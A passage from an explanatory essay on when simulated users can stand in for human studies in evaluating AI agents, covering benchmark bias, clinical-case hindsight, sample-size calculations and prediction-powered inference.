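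In one case, simulator 1 resembled the reference users more closely than simulator 2 on both measures of behaviour, but its success rate was off by 80 percentage points, compared with 20 for simulator 2. Across five reference groups and two measures of behaviour, the correlation between resembling the users and predicting success was negative in six of the ten cases.

That is weak evidence that the aims conflict. With only four simulators in each ranking, random orders would produce at least six negative correlations about one time in eight. Also, a formula, not a person, determined whether each dialogue had succeeded. It relied partly on the simulated user's patience and attitude, which the measures of behaviour did not directly include, so some mismatch was almost inevitable.

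The argument doesn't depend on this experiment. A similarity score reflects many behaviours, while the success rate may depend on only one or two. A simulated customer who writes exactly like a person but never forgets a detail may make the agent look too good. Zhou and colleagues' results with people also fit the argument, since the simulator with the most accurate success rates ranked near the bottom of their index.

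### What happens after validation

Suppose a developer compares a simulator with people, finds that it predicts their results well, and uses it from then on. She has still done a human check, only earlier. Her later results rely on the assumption that the simulator's errors stay the same.

In the earlier model, the human study lets her estimate the shared bias, b + c(a), for the agents that people talked to. A new agent has its own c, which she can only guess from the others. Suppose the simulator overstated success for nine agents by an average of 8 points, with a standard deviation of 4 points between agents. She could subtract 8 points from a tenth agent's simulated rate, but the 95% interval would still be about 10 points in each direction, even with unlimited simulated conversations. That interval assumes the tenth agent is similar to the nine. If it is the first to ask customers for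 a photo of the damaged item, the study contains no evidence about how people respond to that request.

A profile extracted from a recorded session can also include the old agent's choices. In one of Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' sessions, a user wanted speech software that would run on an ordinary processor, and the agent chose two programs. The extracted profile listed those programs as the user's requirements. A simulated user with that profile would insist on them even if a new agent picked equally good alternatives.

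The tasks and the customers can change too. Zhou and colleagues warn that their customer-service findings may not extend to coding or clinical conversations, and that each setting needs its own comparison with people. In Seshadri and colleagues' study, GPT-4o gave more accurate success rates for speakers of Standard American English than for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a developer who validated it with only the first group would have overestimated its accuracy for the second.

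The simulator itself may change if its provider updates the model, even when the agent, tasks and customers stay the same. A shop that keeps the simulator fixed and tests small revisions of one agent for the same customers can probably rely on one human study for many comparisons. If the shop replaces the agent with a different model or moves into another country, the old study may no longer apply, and running more simulated conversations can't show whether it does.

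## Which claims still need a human study?

A developer needs a human study for any claim about how people will fare with an agent, what they will think of it, or what they will do with its advice. Zhou and colleagues likewise conclude that agreement across simulators can't replace a human check for a claim about real users. Agreement is enough to catch a badly broken new version. It is also enough to rank agents roughly, but only after a study has measured how simulators and people differ on similar agents and tasks.

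| Claim | Is agreement across simulators enough? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The new version is much worse than the old one | Yes | A broken tool call fails with any customer |
| These agents fall roughly in this order | After an earlier human check | Simulators help some agents more than others, and only results with people show by how much |
| Of two near-equal agents, this one is better | No | That uneven help can exceed the gap between the agents |
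| The agent succeeds with 75% of real users | No | Any bias the simulators share goes straight into the number |
| The agent serves all groups equally well | No | Simulated people vary less than real ones |
| Users trust the agent, are satisfied, or would use it again | No | These are people's own judgements |
| The result holds in a new domain or population | No | Earlier human checks covered other tasks and people |
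| The agent is safe, given what users understand and do | No | The outcome depends on what people leave out, believe and decide |

### A badly broken version

Suppose a shop updates its agent, and the success rate falls from 74% to 50% with each of three simulators. This could be a false alarm only if the update hurt the agent badly with simulated customers and hardly at all with people. The shop can check by reading the conversations from tasks that used to succeed and now fail. If the agent now sends the wrong order number to the refund tool, it would do the same with a real customer.

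An unchanged score of 74% is weaker evidence. The old version may have asked again when a customer answered only half a question, while the new one guesses. Simulators that always answer in full would give both versions the same score. Agreement across simulators can therefore justify stopping a release, but it can't show that the release is harmless to people.

Simulated customers can also cover more topics than a few volunteers would. Changi Airport Group, which runs Singapore's main airport, had its AskMax chatbot tested with synthetic customer messages. The AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) reports that these messages had to draw on the full range of topics in the chatbot's knowledge base. Evaluators don't need a human study to identify a factual error, such as the chatbot giving a simulated traveller the wrong terminal.

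### Rough orderings and close calls

How large a lead a developer can trust depends on how unevenly the simulators treat agents. In the earlier example of nine agents, the simulator's bias had a standard deviation of 4 points between agents. For the difference between two such agents, the standard deviation is 4 × √2, or 5.7 points. If she has no other reason to prefer either agent, the chance that the simulated leader is also better with people is

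P = Φ(lead / 5.7)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the lead is measured over enough conversations that noise is negligible. The table compares this case with one in which the bias varies three times as much.

| Lead in simulation | Bias varies by 4 points between agents | Bias varies by 12 points between agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 64% | 55% |
| 10 points | 96% | 72% |
| 20 points | over 99% | 88% |

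She needs a study with people to learn which column applies. If the first one does, she can rank widely separated agents by simulation alone as long as the agents and tasks stay similar.

With a 2-point lead, picking the leader is little better than guessing, even in the first column. A wrong choice can still matter, because agents that are nearly equal in simulation may not be nearly equal with people. In the first column, the 95% interval for the true difference runs from 9 points in favour of the other agent to 13 points in favour of the leader.

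### Success rates and cases written in hindsight

An absolute success rate includes all the bias that cancels in a comparison. Some of that bias can come from the task, before a simulator writes anything. For example, benchmarks for diagnostic agents use cases built from hospital records. The agent reads a short account of a patient, orders tests and names a diagnosis. If it orders a test that the hospital never ran, a language model invents the result, often with the final diagnosis in its prompt.

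Such a model might reveal the diagnosis by inventing a result that points to it. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, looked for this leak in cases drawn from 27,489 emergency admissions to one US centre. They trained a classifier on real laboratory results, then used it to predict the diagnosis from invented ones. Adding the diagnosis to the simulator's prompt raised the classifier's accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. None of their five preregistered simulator tests found a leak, and the invented results were less informative than real ones.

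The larger problem was the account the agent reads at the start, which a language model usually writes from notes that doctors completed after they knew the diagnosis. Zhu, Li and Mao gave four language models different accounts of the same 1,053 patients and asked the models to choose among 50 groups of diagnoses.

| What the model read | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Information recorded on arrival, plus earlier medical history | 25.4% |
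| Summary in the style of a benchmark | 39.7% |
| History from the discharge notes | 45.3% |

Deleting the names of diagnoses from every text left the gaps almost unchanged. A registered replication with other patients also found the gaps, though they were somewhat smaller. The gaps are an upper limit on the effect of hindsight, because the arrival records lack the patient's own account of the illness, which a doctor at the bedside would have heard.

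Six agents that could order examinations also scored higher with the later texts, by 7.2 points with the summary and 12.5 with the discharge history. But the agents ranked nearly the same with the summary as with the arrival records, with 14 of the 15 pairs keeping their order (Kendall's τ = 0.87). A developer could have used the benchmark to rank these agents but not to predict their accuracy in a hospital.

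These agents read the case directly, but the same problem could affect a simulated patient. If the simulator's instruction comes from a discharge summary, the simulated patient will mention the symptoms that turned out to matter, whichever model is used. A human actor given the same instruction would probably mention them too, so replacing the simulator with an actor wouldn't expose the error. The instruction has to contain only what the patient knew on arrival, or the study has to recruit people with medical problems of their own.

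The invented test results may still matter for some agents. In 175 cases of diseases that doctors usually diagnose from laboratory tests, the larger of two agents listed the right diagnosis among its top five 8.0 percentage points more often with invented results than with real ones (95% interval 2.3 to 13.7). The simulator that invented these results had both the history and the diagnosis. Real patients sometimes have normal results where their disease usually causes abnormal ones. The simulator changed 61% of these normal results to the typical abnormal value, compared with 39% when it had only the patient's sex and main complaint. Zhu, Li and Mao chose these 175 cases after the main test was inconclusive, so the result is more a reason to run another test than a finding.

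### Equal service and new populations

A test of whether an agent serves everyone equally well needs simulated users who differ from one another as much as real people do. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares psychiatric patients simulated by 17 models with real respondents on eight symptom questionnaires. The simulated patients answered like an average patient. They remained less varied than the real respondents even with changes to the prompt, published personas, larger models or reasoning.

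A narrower spread matters most for unusual users. Suppose an agent fails with people whose anxiety is more than two standard deviations above average, who make up 2.3% of a normally distributed population. If simulated users have the same average but only 60% of the spread, the same level of anxiety lies 3.3 of their standard deviations above average, and only about one in 2,300 will reach it. A thousand real users would include about 23 such people, whereas a thousand simulated ones would most likely include none. (The 60% is invented, and questionnaire answers may vary differently from behaviour in a conversation.)

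Adding a group's name to the prompt doesn't solve this, since a simulator may produce an average member of each group. It may also leave out whatever makes the agent fail. GPT-4o, for example, did not reproduce the 11-point gap between speakers of two American English dialects.

Some developers ask experts to check that a simulated user fits its description. For *Ask or Answer* (2026), a study of how to respond to health misinformation, three PhD students in health informatics rated whether the simulated users in 100 dialogues matched their assigned levels of health literacy and attachment to a false belief. Such ratings can catch a simulator that departs from its profile. But the raters compared the dialogues with a written description, so their approval isn't evidence that people with low health literacy would reply in the same way. Claims about how those people reply still need a study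 that includes them.

Claims about a new domain also need a human study, even when the population stays the same. A study of refunds, for example, doesn't show whether simulated patients remember when their symptoms began.

### Trust, satisfaction and willingness to return

Claims about user satisfaction still need a human study. Language models give agents higher ratings than people do, so several simulators can agree on a satisfaction score that is too high. The reward can't replace human ratings either, because the participants recruited by Zhou and colleagues gave nearly the same ratings for efficiency and human-likeness whether or not the agent earned the reward.

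An earlier human study can still make simulation useful for some questions about perception. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) measured how often chatbots showed 14 human-like behaviours, including expressing emotions, showing empathy and claiming a personal history. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user in 960 conversations with each of four chatbots. Three judge models labelled the replies for every behaviour except first-person pronouns, which the researchers counted directly.

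The researchers then repeated the test for two of the chatbots with Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o as the simulated user. The frequencies changed, but the four categories of behaviour stayed in the same order of frequency. Relationship-building, such as empathy and validation, was the most common, followed by claims about internal states. The three simulators therefore agreed on what the chatbots did, but that couldn't show whether this behaviour would make people see the chatbots as more human.

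To find out, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 1,101 adults and randomly assigned each to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, one instructed to show many of the behaviours and the other to show few. After chatting for 10 to 20 minutes, participants rated how human-like the chatbot seemed on a five-point scale. The first version averaged 4.0 and the second 3.25. Based on the published test statistic, a random participant from the first group would give a higher rating than one from the second about 71% of the time, counting ties as half.

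A second measure, which is weaker evidence than the survey, used participants' written descriptions of the chatbot. The median odds that a participant's wording treated the chatbot as human were four to one in the first group and three to one in the second. Ibrahim and colleagues report p < 0.05 for this difference, but their test statistic gives a p-value above 0.05 if the test covered all 1,101 participants.

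The study supports using simulated conversations to predict a large difference in how human a chatbot seems. Ibrahim and colleagues treat it as a one-off validation and rerun only the automatic part for each new chatbot. That is reasonable for chatbots that differ as much as these two versions did, but it isn't enough to rank the four original chatbots, which behaved similarly, because no participant compared them. The instructions could also have changed the chatbot's warmth or the length of its replies, which might explain some of the difference. People don't necessarily trust a chatbot that seems human or want to use it again, so claims about trust or repeat use would need their own measurements.

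### Advice that people have to act on

When an agent gives medical advice, the result depends on what the person tells it and what they do with the answer. Bean and colleagues tested both in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a randomised trial later published in *Nature Medicine*. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical situations. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports ten scenarios, including a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who constantly feels out of breath.

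Each participant used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or belonged to a control group that could use its normal sources, mostly search engines. Participants then named a condition that might explain the symptoms and said where the person should seek help. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the chatbots. The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, gives these results:

| | Relevant condition identified | Right place to seek care |
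|---|---|---|
| Chatbot alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | 34.5% | below 44.2% |

Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* reports that chatbot users were less likely than the control group to identify the condition and no better at choosing where to go for care. Simulating chatbot conversations alone couldn't have established this, because the comparison depends on what people do without a chatbot.

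Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients. The Doctor reports that the chatbots did much worse with people than with these simulated patients. According to Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice*, one reason is that people, unlike simulated patients, often left out relevant information. If several simulators all recite every symptom in the scenario, they will agree that the chatbot is helpful and all be wrong for the same reason.

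Missing information may not explain the whole 60-point drop in identifying conditions, because the first row of the table gives the score for the chatbot's answer and the second gives the score for the participant's. A chatbot might suggest three conditions, including the right one, and the participant might choose another. The drop for where to seek care is much smaller, about 12 points, partly because the chatbots alone were right only 56.3% of the time, and better communication could not have fixed the chatbots' own errors.

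The participants weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it better than someone who has read about it, or might panic and describe it worse. But *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, found that real users may also unintentionally omit context, which can lead to misleading answers.

The three chatbots are also old now. The researchers reply that studies of newer versions in patient triage suggest the same problems remain. But a newer chatbot that asks better questions might do much better than 34.5%, so nobody should quote that figure as the accuracy of current systems. To claim that such a chatbot has solved the problem, its developer would have to show that people who use it make better decisions.

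### When a human study isn't worth its cost

Human studies are slower and more expensive than simulation. Dou and colleagues collected over 300 hours of conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues paid $20 an hour, so the chats alone would have cost between about $3,700 and $7,300, not counting survey time and recruitment platform fees. One pass through τ²-bench costs about $40. A team that edits its agent's prompt every day can't wait for an ethics review and a new group of participants each time.

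A human study may also be unrealistic, because its participants can be poor stand-ins for real users. Dou and colleagues found that people given a random problem or topic tend to have shallow, generic conversations, so they let their own participants choose.

In some fields, researchers use actors to protect real users. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), board-certified psychiatrists played the patients in 60 scenarios. Each actor had a role sheet with the patient's history, psychological defences and triggers for disclosing more. The actor consulted both an ordinary model and one trained in simulation, without knowing which was which. According to the paper, this method spares patients from an experimental system but doesn't reproduce real care.

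A psychiatrist playing a patient may also describe symptoms more clearly than a real patient would. If the role sheet determines when the patient mentions suicidal thoughts, a simulator with the same sheet might behave much like the psychiatrist. Such a study helps establish whether experts consider an agent's questions safe and competent, but it is weaker evidence about what frightened patients would tell the agent.

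Many engineering decisions don't need a human study. A developer checking whether last night's change broke the refund tool would learn almost nothing from 50 volunteers. She could also release a small, reversible change to a few customers and watch for complaints, which is itself a human check. That approach is much harder to defend when the first customers could be harmed, for example if a chatbot persuaded someone with a dangerous headache to stay at home.

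## How large must the human study be, and how can simulation reduce it?

About 350 independent conversations with people are enough to measure one agent's success rate to within 5 percentage points. Finding out which of two agents is better takes about 160 conversations per agent if their success rates differ by 15 points, and more than 1,400 if they differ by 5. Simulated conversations can reduce these numbers, but probably not by much with current simulators.

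Zhou and colleagues recommend that researchers use simulators to compare agents broadly, then have people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers each domain and includes both easier and harder ones. They also recommend reporting whether the ranking and the main conclusions stay the same.

### Choosing the agents and tasks

The human study needs more than one agent, because results with a single agent can't separate b from c(a) in the earlier model. The same problem affects judge models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that comparing models is more fragile than estimating one model's accuracy, because a correction for the judge's errors may not work equally well for every model being compared.

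It's safer for the human study to include some lower-ranked agents as well as the ones that did best in simulation, especially if the lower-ranked agents talk to customers differently, such as by asking one question at a time. In EIBench, a human check of only the top three from either simulator would have missed the two Gemini models that people liked best.

Choosing tasks based only on simulator results causes similar trouble. If the developer picks the tasks on which simulators disagree, she misses the errors they share. If she picks the tasks that always failed in simulation, regression to the mean will distort the comparison with people. She can still use simulated results to group tasks by difficulty, as long as she then draws tasks at random within each group and compares the human results with a new set of simulated runs.

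If she draws more heavily from some groups, she has to weight the results. Suppose 60% of a shop's tasks are easy and 40% are hard, but the human set contains equal numbers of each. If the agent succeeds on 80% of the easy tasks and 40% of the hard ones, the plain average is 60%, but the weighted estimate for all the shop's tasks is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 40% = 64%.

### How many conversations?

For one agent with success rate p, the number of independent conversations needed for a given margin of error at 95% confidence is

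n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

For a margin of 0.05 and p = 0.64, about the rate Zhou and colleagues found with people, n is about 354. Halving the margin would quadruple n.

To detect a difference between two agents, the developer also chooses the power, which is the chance that the study finds the difference if it exists. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level,

n per agent = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / difference²

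Near a success rate of 65%, this gives about 160 conversations per agent for a 15-point difference and about 1,430 for a 5-point one. At 160 each, three agents would need 480 conversations, close to the 495 that Zhou and colleagues collected for a single agent.

A study with 160 conversations per agent can't confirm a close ranking. An agent that is truly 5 points better would come out behind about 17% of the time. A report that "the ranking held" is therefore hard to interpret unless it also gives the differences and their intervals.

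Measuring how much the simulators' bias varies between agents is harder still. With 160 conversations per agent, each human success rate has a standard error of about 3.8 points, so the gap between simulation and people would appear to vary by about 4 points from agent to agent even if the true bias were identical for all of them. Even without this noise, four agents are too few for a precise estimate. If the standard deviation measured across them were 4 points, the true value could be anywhere from about 2 to 15.

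### When tasks and participants repeat

These figures assume that every conversation uses a new task and a new person. In practice, several people often attempt the same task, and their results resemble each other because some tasks are harder than others. The earlier formula for correlated simulators applies here too. If m people attempt each task, and two results on the same task have correlation q, then n conversations count as

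n / (1 + (m − 1)q)

independent ones. The earlier beta model of τ-bench difficulty implies q = 0.4. On that assumption, three conversations on each of 165 tasks count as 275, not 495, and the margin is 5.7 points instead of 4.2. Adding people can't reduce it below about 4.6 points, because 165 tasks are only a sample of what customers might ask.

This applies if the claim is about tasks of this kind in general. If the developer cares only about those 165 tasks, repeating them narrows the margin to about 3.3 points.

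Giving every agent the same tasks also reduces the number of conversations needed to compare them, because a hard task lowers all their scores and much of its effect cancels out when the scores are compared. If two agents' results on the same task have a correlation of 0.3, the number needed per agent falls from 160 to about 110, or from 1,430 to about 1,000.

Each participant can also have more than one conversation. Seshadri and colleagues, for instance, gave each person four tasks. If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, using four conversations per person would raise the number of conversations needed from 354 to about 460, but the study would need only 115 people. Each participant should get different tasks in random order, since even new tasks become easier once a participant knows how the agent works.

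### Correcting the simulated average

In *Prediction-Powered Inference*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) describe a way to combine a few trusted measurements with many easily obtained predictions. They developed it for machine-learning predictions in general, such as predicted protein structures. For simulated users, the prediction is whether the agent succeeds on a task with the simulator, and the trusted measurement is whether it succeeds with a person.

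The developer draws n tasks at random and runs each one with both a person and the simulator. She runs N further tasks with the simulator only. The estimate is

success rate with people ≈ simulated average on the N tasks + average of (human − simulated) on the n tasks

The second term measures the simulator's bias, including any bias that it shares with other simulators. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(V_gap / n + V_sim / N)

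where V_gap is the variance of the human-minus-simulated differences and V_sim is the variance of the simulated results.

Suppose a shop has 2,200 tasks and asks people to complete 200 of them. On the other 2,000, the agent succeeds with the simulator 74% of the time. The invented results on the 200 shared tasks are:

| | Success with simulator | Failure with simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Success with a person | 112 | 12 |
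| Failure with a person | 34 | 42 |

The agent succeeded on 124 of these tasks (62%) with people and 146 (73%) with the simulator, a gap of 11 points. Simulation alone would have given an estimate of 74% with a margin of 1.9 points, but that margin doesn't account for the simulator's bias. Subtracting the gap gives a corrected estimate of 74 − 11 = 63%.

But the corrected estimate has a margin of 6.7 points, the same as the 200 human conversations alone would have given. The differences between human and simulated results vary nearly as much as the human results themselves, so subtracting them adds about as much noise as it removes.

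A tuned weight fixes this:

estimate = human average + λ × (simulated average on the N tasks − simulated average on the n tasks)

With λ = 1 this is the same estimate as before, and with λ = 0 it ignores the simulator. The best λ is

λ = Cov(human, simulated) / ((1 + n/N) × V_sim)

which is about 0.5 here. The estimate becomes 62 + 0.5 × (74 − 73) = 62.5%, and the margin falls to 5.9 points. The 200 human conversations now count as about 258.

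With unlimited simulation, the human conversations would count as 1/(1 − r²) times as many, where r is the correlation between simulated and human results across tasks. In the example, r is 0.5, so they would count as at most 267 conversations. The next table shows how many human conversations the earlier targets would require with unlimited simulation.

| r | Each human conversation counts as | One agent within 5 points | Two agents 15 points apart, per agent | Two agents 5 points apart, per agent |
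|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 354 | 160 | 1,430 |
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 322 | 146 | 1,300 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 266 | 120 | 1,070 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 127 | 58 | 515 |

The method makes no assumption about how good the simulator is. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) separately found that the method's intervals and error rates were valid, whereas an older correction needed very strong assumptions to be valid. But the tasks in the human study must be a random sample of the whole pool, and the simulator must be independent of the human results. If the developer rewrites the simulator's prompt to match those 200 conversations and then uses the same conversations for the correction, the interval will be too narrow.

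She also needs simulated tasks that no person has attempted. Zhou and colleagues' participants covered all 165 tasks, so simulation could not improve the estimate for that set. The method suits a benchmark such as the telecom part of τ²-bench, where a program can generate thousands of tasks.

### How high can the correlation go?

A correlation of r = 0.5 is probably optimistic for current simulators. Kantharuban and Mueller's best match score, 0.62, corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.25. At that correlation, 100 human conversations combined with simulation are as informative as about 107 human conversations alone.

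Luck limits r even for a simulator that behaves exactly like a person. If difficulty varies as in the beta model, one run with such a simulator would have a correlation of 0.4 with one human result. Averaging many runs per task would raise r to √0.4, or 0.63, and each human conversation would then count as 1.67 conversations. The factor of 2.8 in the table is possible only if success depends much less on luck, and more on the task, than in the beta model.

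Using several simulators helps for the same reason as repeating runs. If k simulators each have correlation r₁ with the human results and correlation q with one another, their average has correlation

r = r₁ × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)q))

With r₁ = 0.5 and q = 0.7, using three simulators raises r to 0.56, so each human conversation counts as 1.45 conversations instead of 1.33. If the simulators are nearly identical, with q = 0.95, each counts as only 1.35.

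### At most twice the data?

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased method can gain more than a factor of 1/(1 − r²) when the proxy and true results are both pass or fail and the method has no other information about the tasks. They also showed that the gain can't exceed a factor of two when the proxy result agrees with the true one at least half the time, but no more often than the agent succeeds.

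The motivating case is a judge model that evaluates a stronger model. A judge that answers exam questions less accurately than the model it grades meets the condition. A simulated user doesn't attempt the agent's task, but a developer can still check the condition because it depends only on the two percentages. In the shop example, the simulated and human results agree on 154 of 200 tasks (77%), while the agent succeeds with 62% of people. The condition fails, so the factor-of-two limit doesn't apply.

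The researchers extend the limit to such cases. If the simulator's result is wrong ε times as often as the agent fails, the gain is at most 2/ε. In the example, the simulator is wrong on 46 tasks and the agent fails on 76 with people, so ε is 0.61 and the limit is 3.3. The actual gain is far smaller because r is only 0.5.

The factor-of-two limit matters more for very good agents. If an agent succeeds with 90% of people, the limit applies unless the simulated results match the human ones on more than 90% of tasks. High agreement alone isn't enough. If the agent almost always succeeds with a simulator, the simulated results would match the human ones about 90% of the time but would be almost useless for predicting which tasks fail. Dorner and colleagues show that agreement can be arbitrarily close to perfect while r is zero.

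In their own tests on exam questions and chatbot comparisons, the possible gain stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged a much weaker one. With graded scores instead of pass or fail, it slightly exceeded two in one more case. They report that earlier applications rarely gained more than 50%. They also note that the bias can differ greatly between models, so it must be estimated separately for each. A developer who wants corrected success rates for five agents therefore needs human conversations with all five.

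### Simulated participants in social science

Social scientists face the same choice when they use language models as subjects in surveys or experiments. *Large Language Models* (2024), which applies econometrics to research with such models, recommends collecting at least some human responses, so that simulated subjects amplify human ones without fully replacing them.

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) compare this kind of statistical calibration with a more common approach, in which researchers show that a model matches people in one setting and then use it without human participants in a related one. They argue that the common approach can help researchers explore ideas but doesn't support firm conclusions about people, because it can't rule out systematic bias.

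Checking simulations against only some human results can mislead. In a study of 156 published experiments, language models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. A researcher who checked only the effects that were significant with people would have thought the models were accurate. Similarly, a developer who asks people to confirm only the improvements seen in simulation won't learn how often simulators miss a change that matters to people. To find out, she also needs to test some changes that made no difference in simulation.

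Hullman and colleagues also caution that calibration may bring only modest gains when human behaviour varies a lot. For agent tests, for example, the gain has a ceiling of 1.67 under the beta model.

### What a larger sample can't fix

All these calculations treat the human result as the truth, so they can't correct for an unrepresentative human study. If participants play customers from an instruction sheet, the corrected success rate is an estimate for people playing customers. Adding participants won't remove any difference between these role-players and people with real needs. The developer could estimate that difference by letting a few real customers use the agent and comparing their results with the role-players' on similar requests, provided that a mistake would be easy to undo.

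Recruitment also limits the claim. Zhou and colleagues' US participants had a median age of 37, and 66% identified as White. In a 354-person study, a group that is a tenth of the sample contributes about 35 conversations, so its result has a margin of error of 16 points. A study would need about 320 conversations from each group to detect a difference like the 11-point gap between two dialect groups described earlier.

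Participants may also use AI themselves. Someone paid per conversation could paste the instruction into a chatbot and send its replies to the agent, and the study would then count a simulator as a human. If one in five participants did this, a true gap of 14 points between simulated and human success would shrink to about 11, and the estimate of r would be too high. Larger samples wouldn't remove this error, because it is in the human data that the correction relies on.

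Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 score each conversation from 0 to 100, with 80 as the passing score. They told it to check whether the survey answers looked AI-generated, but not whether the chat messages did, even though AI help there would affect the agent's success rate. But a filter that rejects fluent, polite messages might remove real people who write that way. Blocking copy and paste and recording how long people take to type would give evidence that doesn't depend on writing style.

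The sample size also depends on the measure. Zhou and colleagues' survey included the number of clarifying questions, the effort of answering them and how smooth the conversation was. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1 point, 160 conversations per agent are enough to detect a difference of about 0.3 points. Recording both the reward and the ratings takes little effort, but the developer should decide beforehand which one her claim depends on. If two agents don't really differ, comparing them on eight ratings gives up to a one-in-three chance that at least one difference will look significant.

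### Calibrate, trust and repeat

After the study, the developer must decide how long to rely on it. In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani and colleagues propose a cycle they call calibrate-then-trust. A team first runs a full audit on a representative benchmark to learn where its automated test, a simulator plus a judge model, ranks agents correctly. The team then uses that test for everyday decisions within that range. Rather than following a fixed schedule, it repeats the audit when the judge, the simulator or the set of candidate agents changes, or when the candidates are nearly equal.

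Their audit uses the benchmark's reward as the reference. For claims about people, a team can follow the same cycle with a human study as the reference.

For routine changes, Bodhwani and colleagues suggest first checking whether each conversation ran to its end, which costs nothing. Among their 12 versions of one agent, this check's ranking matched the reward's ranking slightly better than the judge's did (a Spearman's ρ of 0.87 against 0.80), because the broken versions mostly stopped too early. In the comparison of 25 agents, however, only 3.5% of the 1,485 failures were conversations that had been cut off, so the check would have missed nearly all the failures.

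They also tried to correct the simulated test by weighting its six characters according to human ratings. This raised the correlation with the reward from 0.71 to 0.80, but on a character they had left out, the correlation was 0.68, lower than with no correction. A combination of the four judges also did worse on agents left out of the fitting. Six characters are few to learn from, so another correction might do better, but a developer shouldn't assume that one fitted to old agents will work for a new one.

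Prediction-powered inference avoids this problem because it measures the gap again with the new agent. But a small follow-up study can detect only large changes in the gap. With the variability in the shop example, 50 new human conversations would measure the gap to within 13 points, and 200 to within 6.5.
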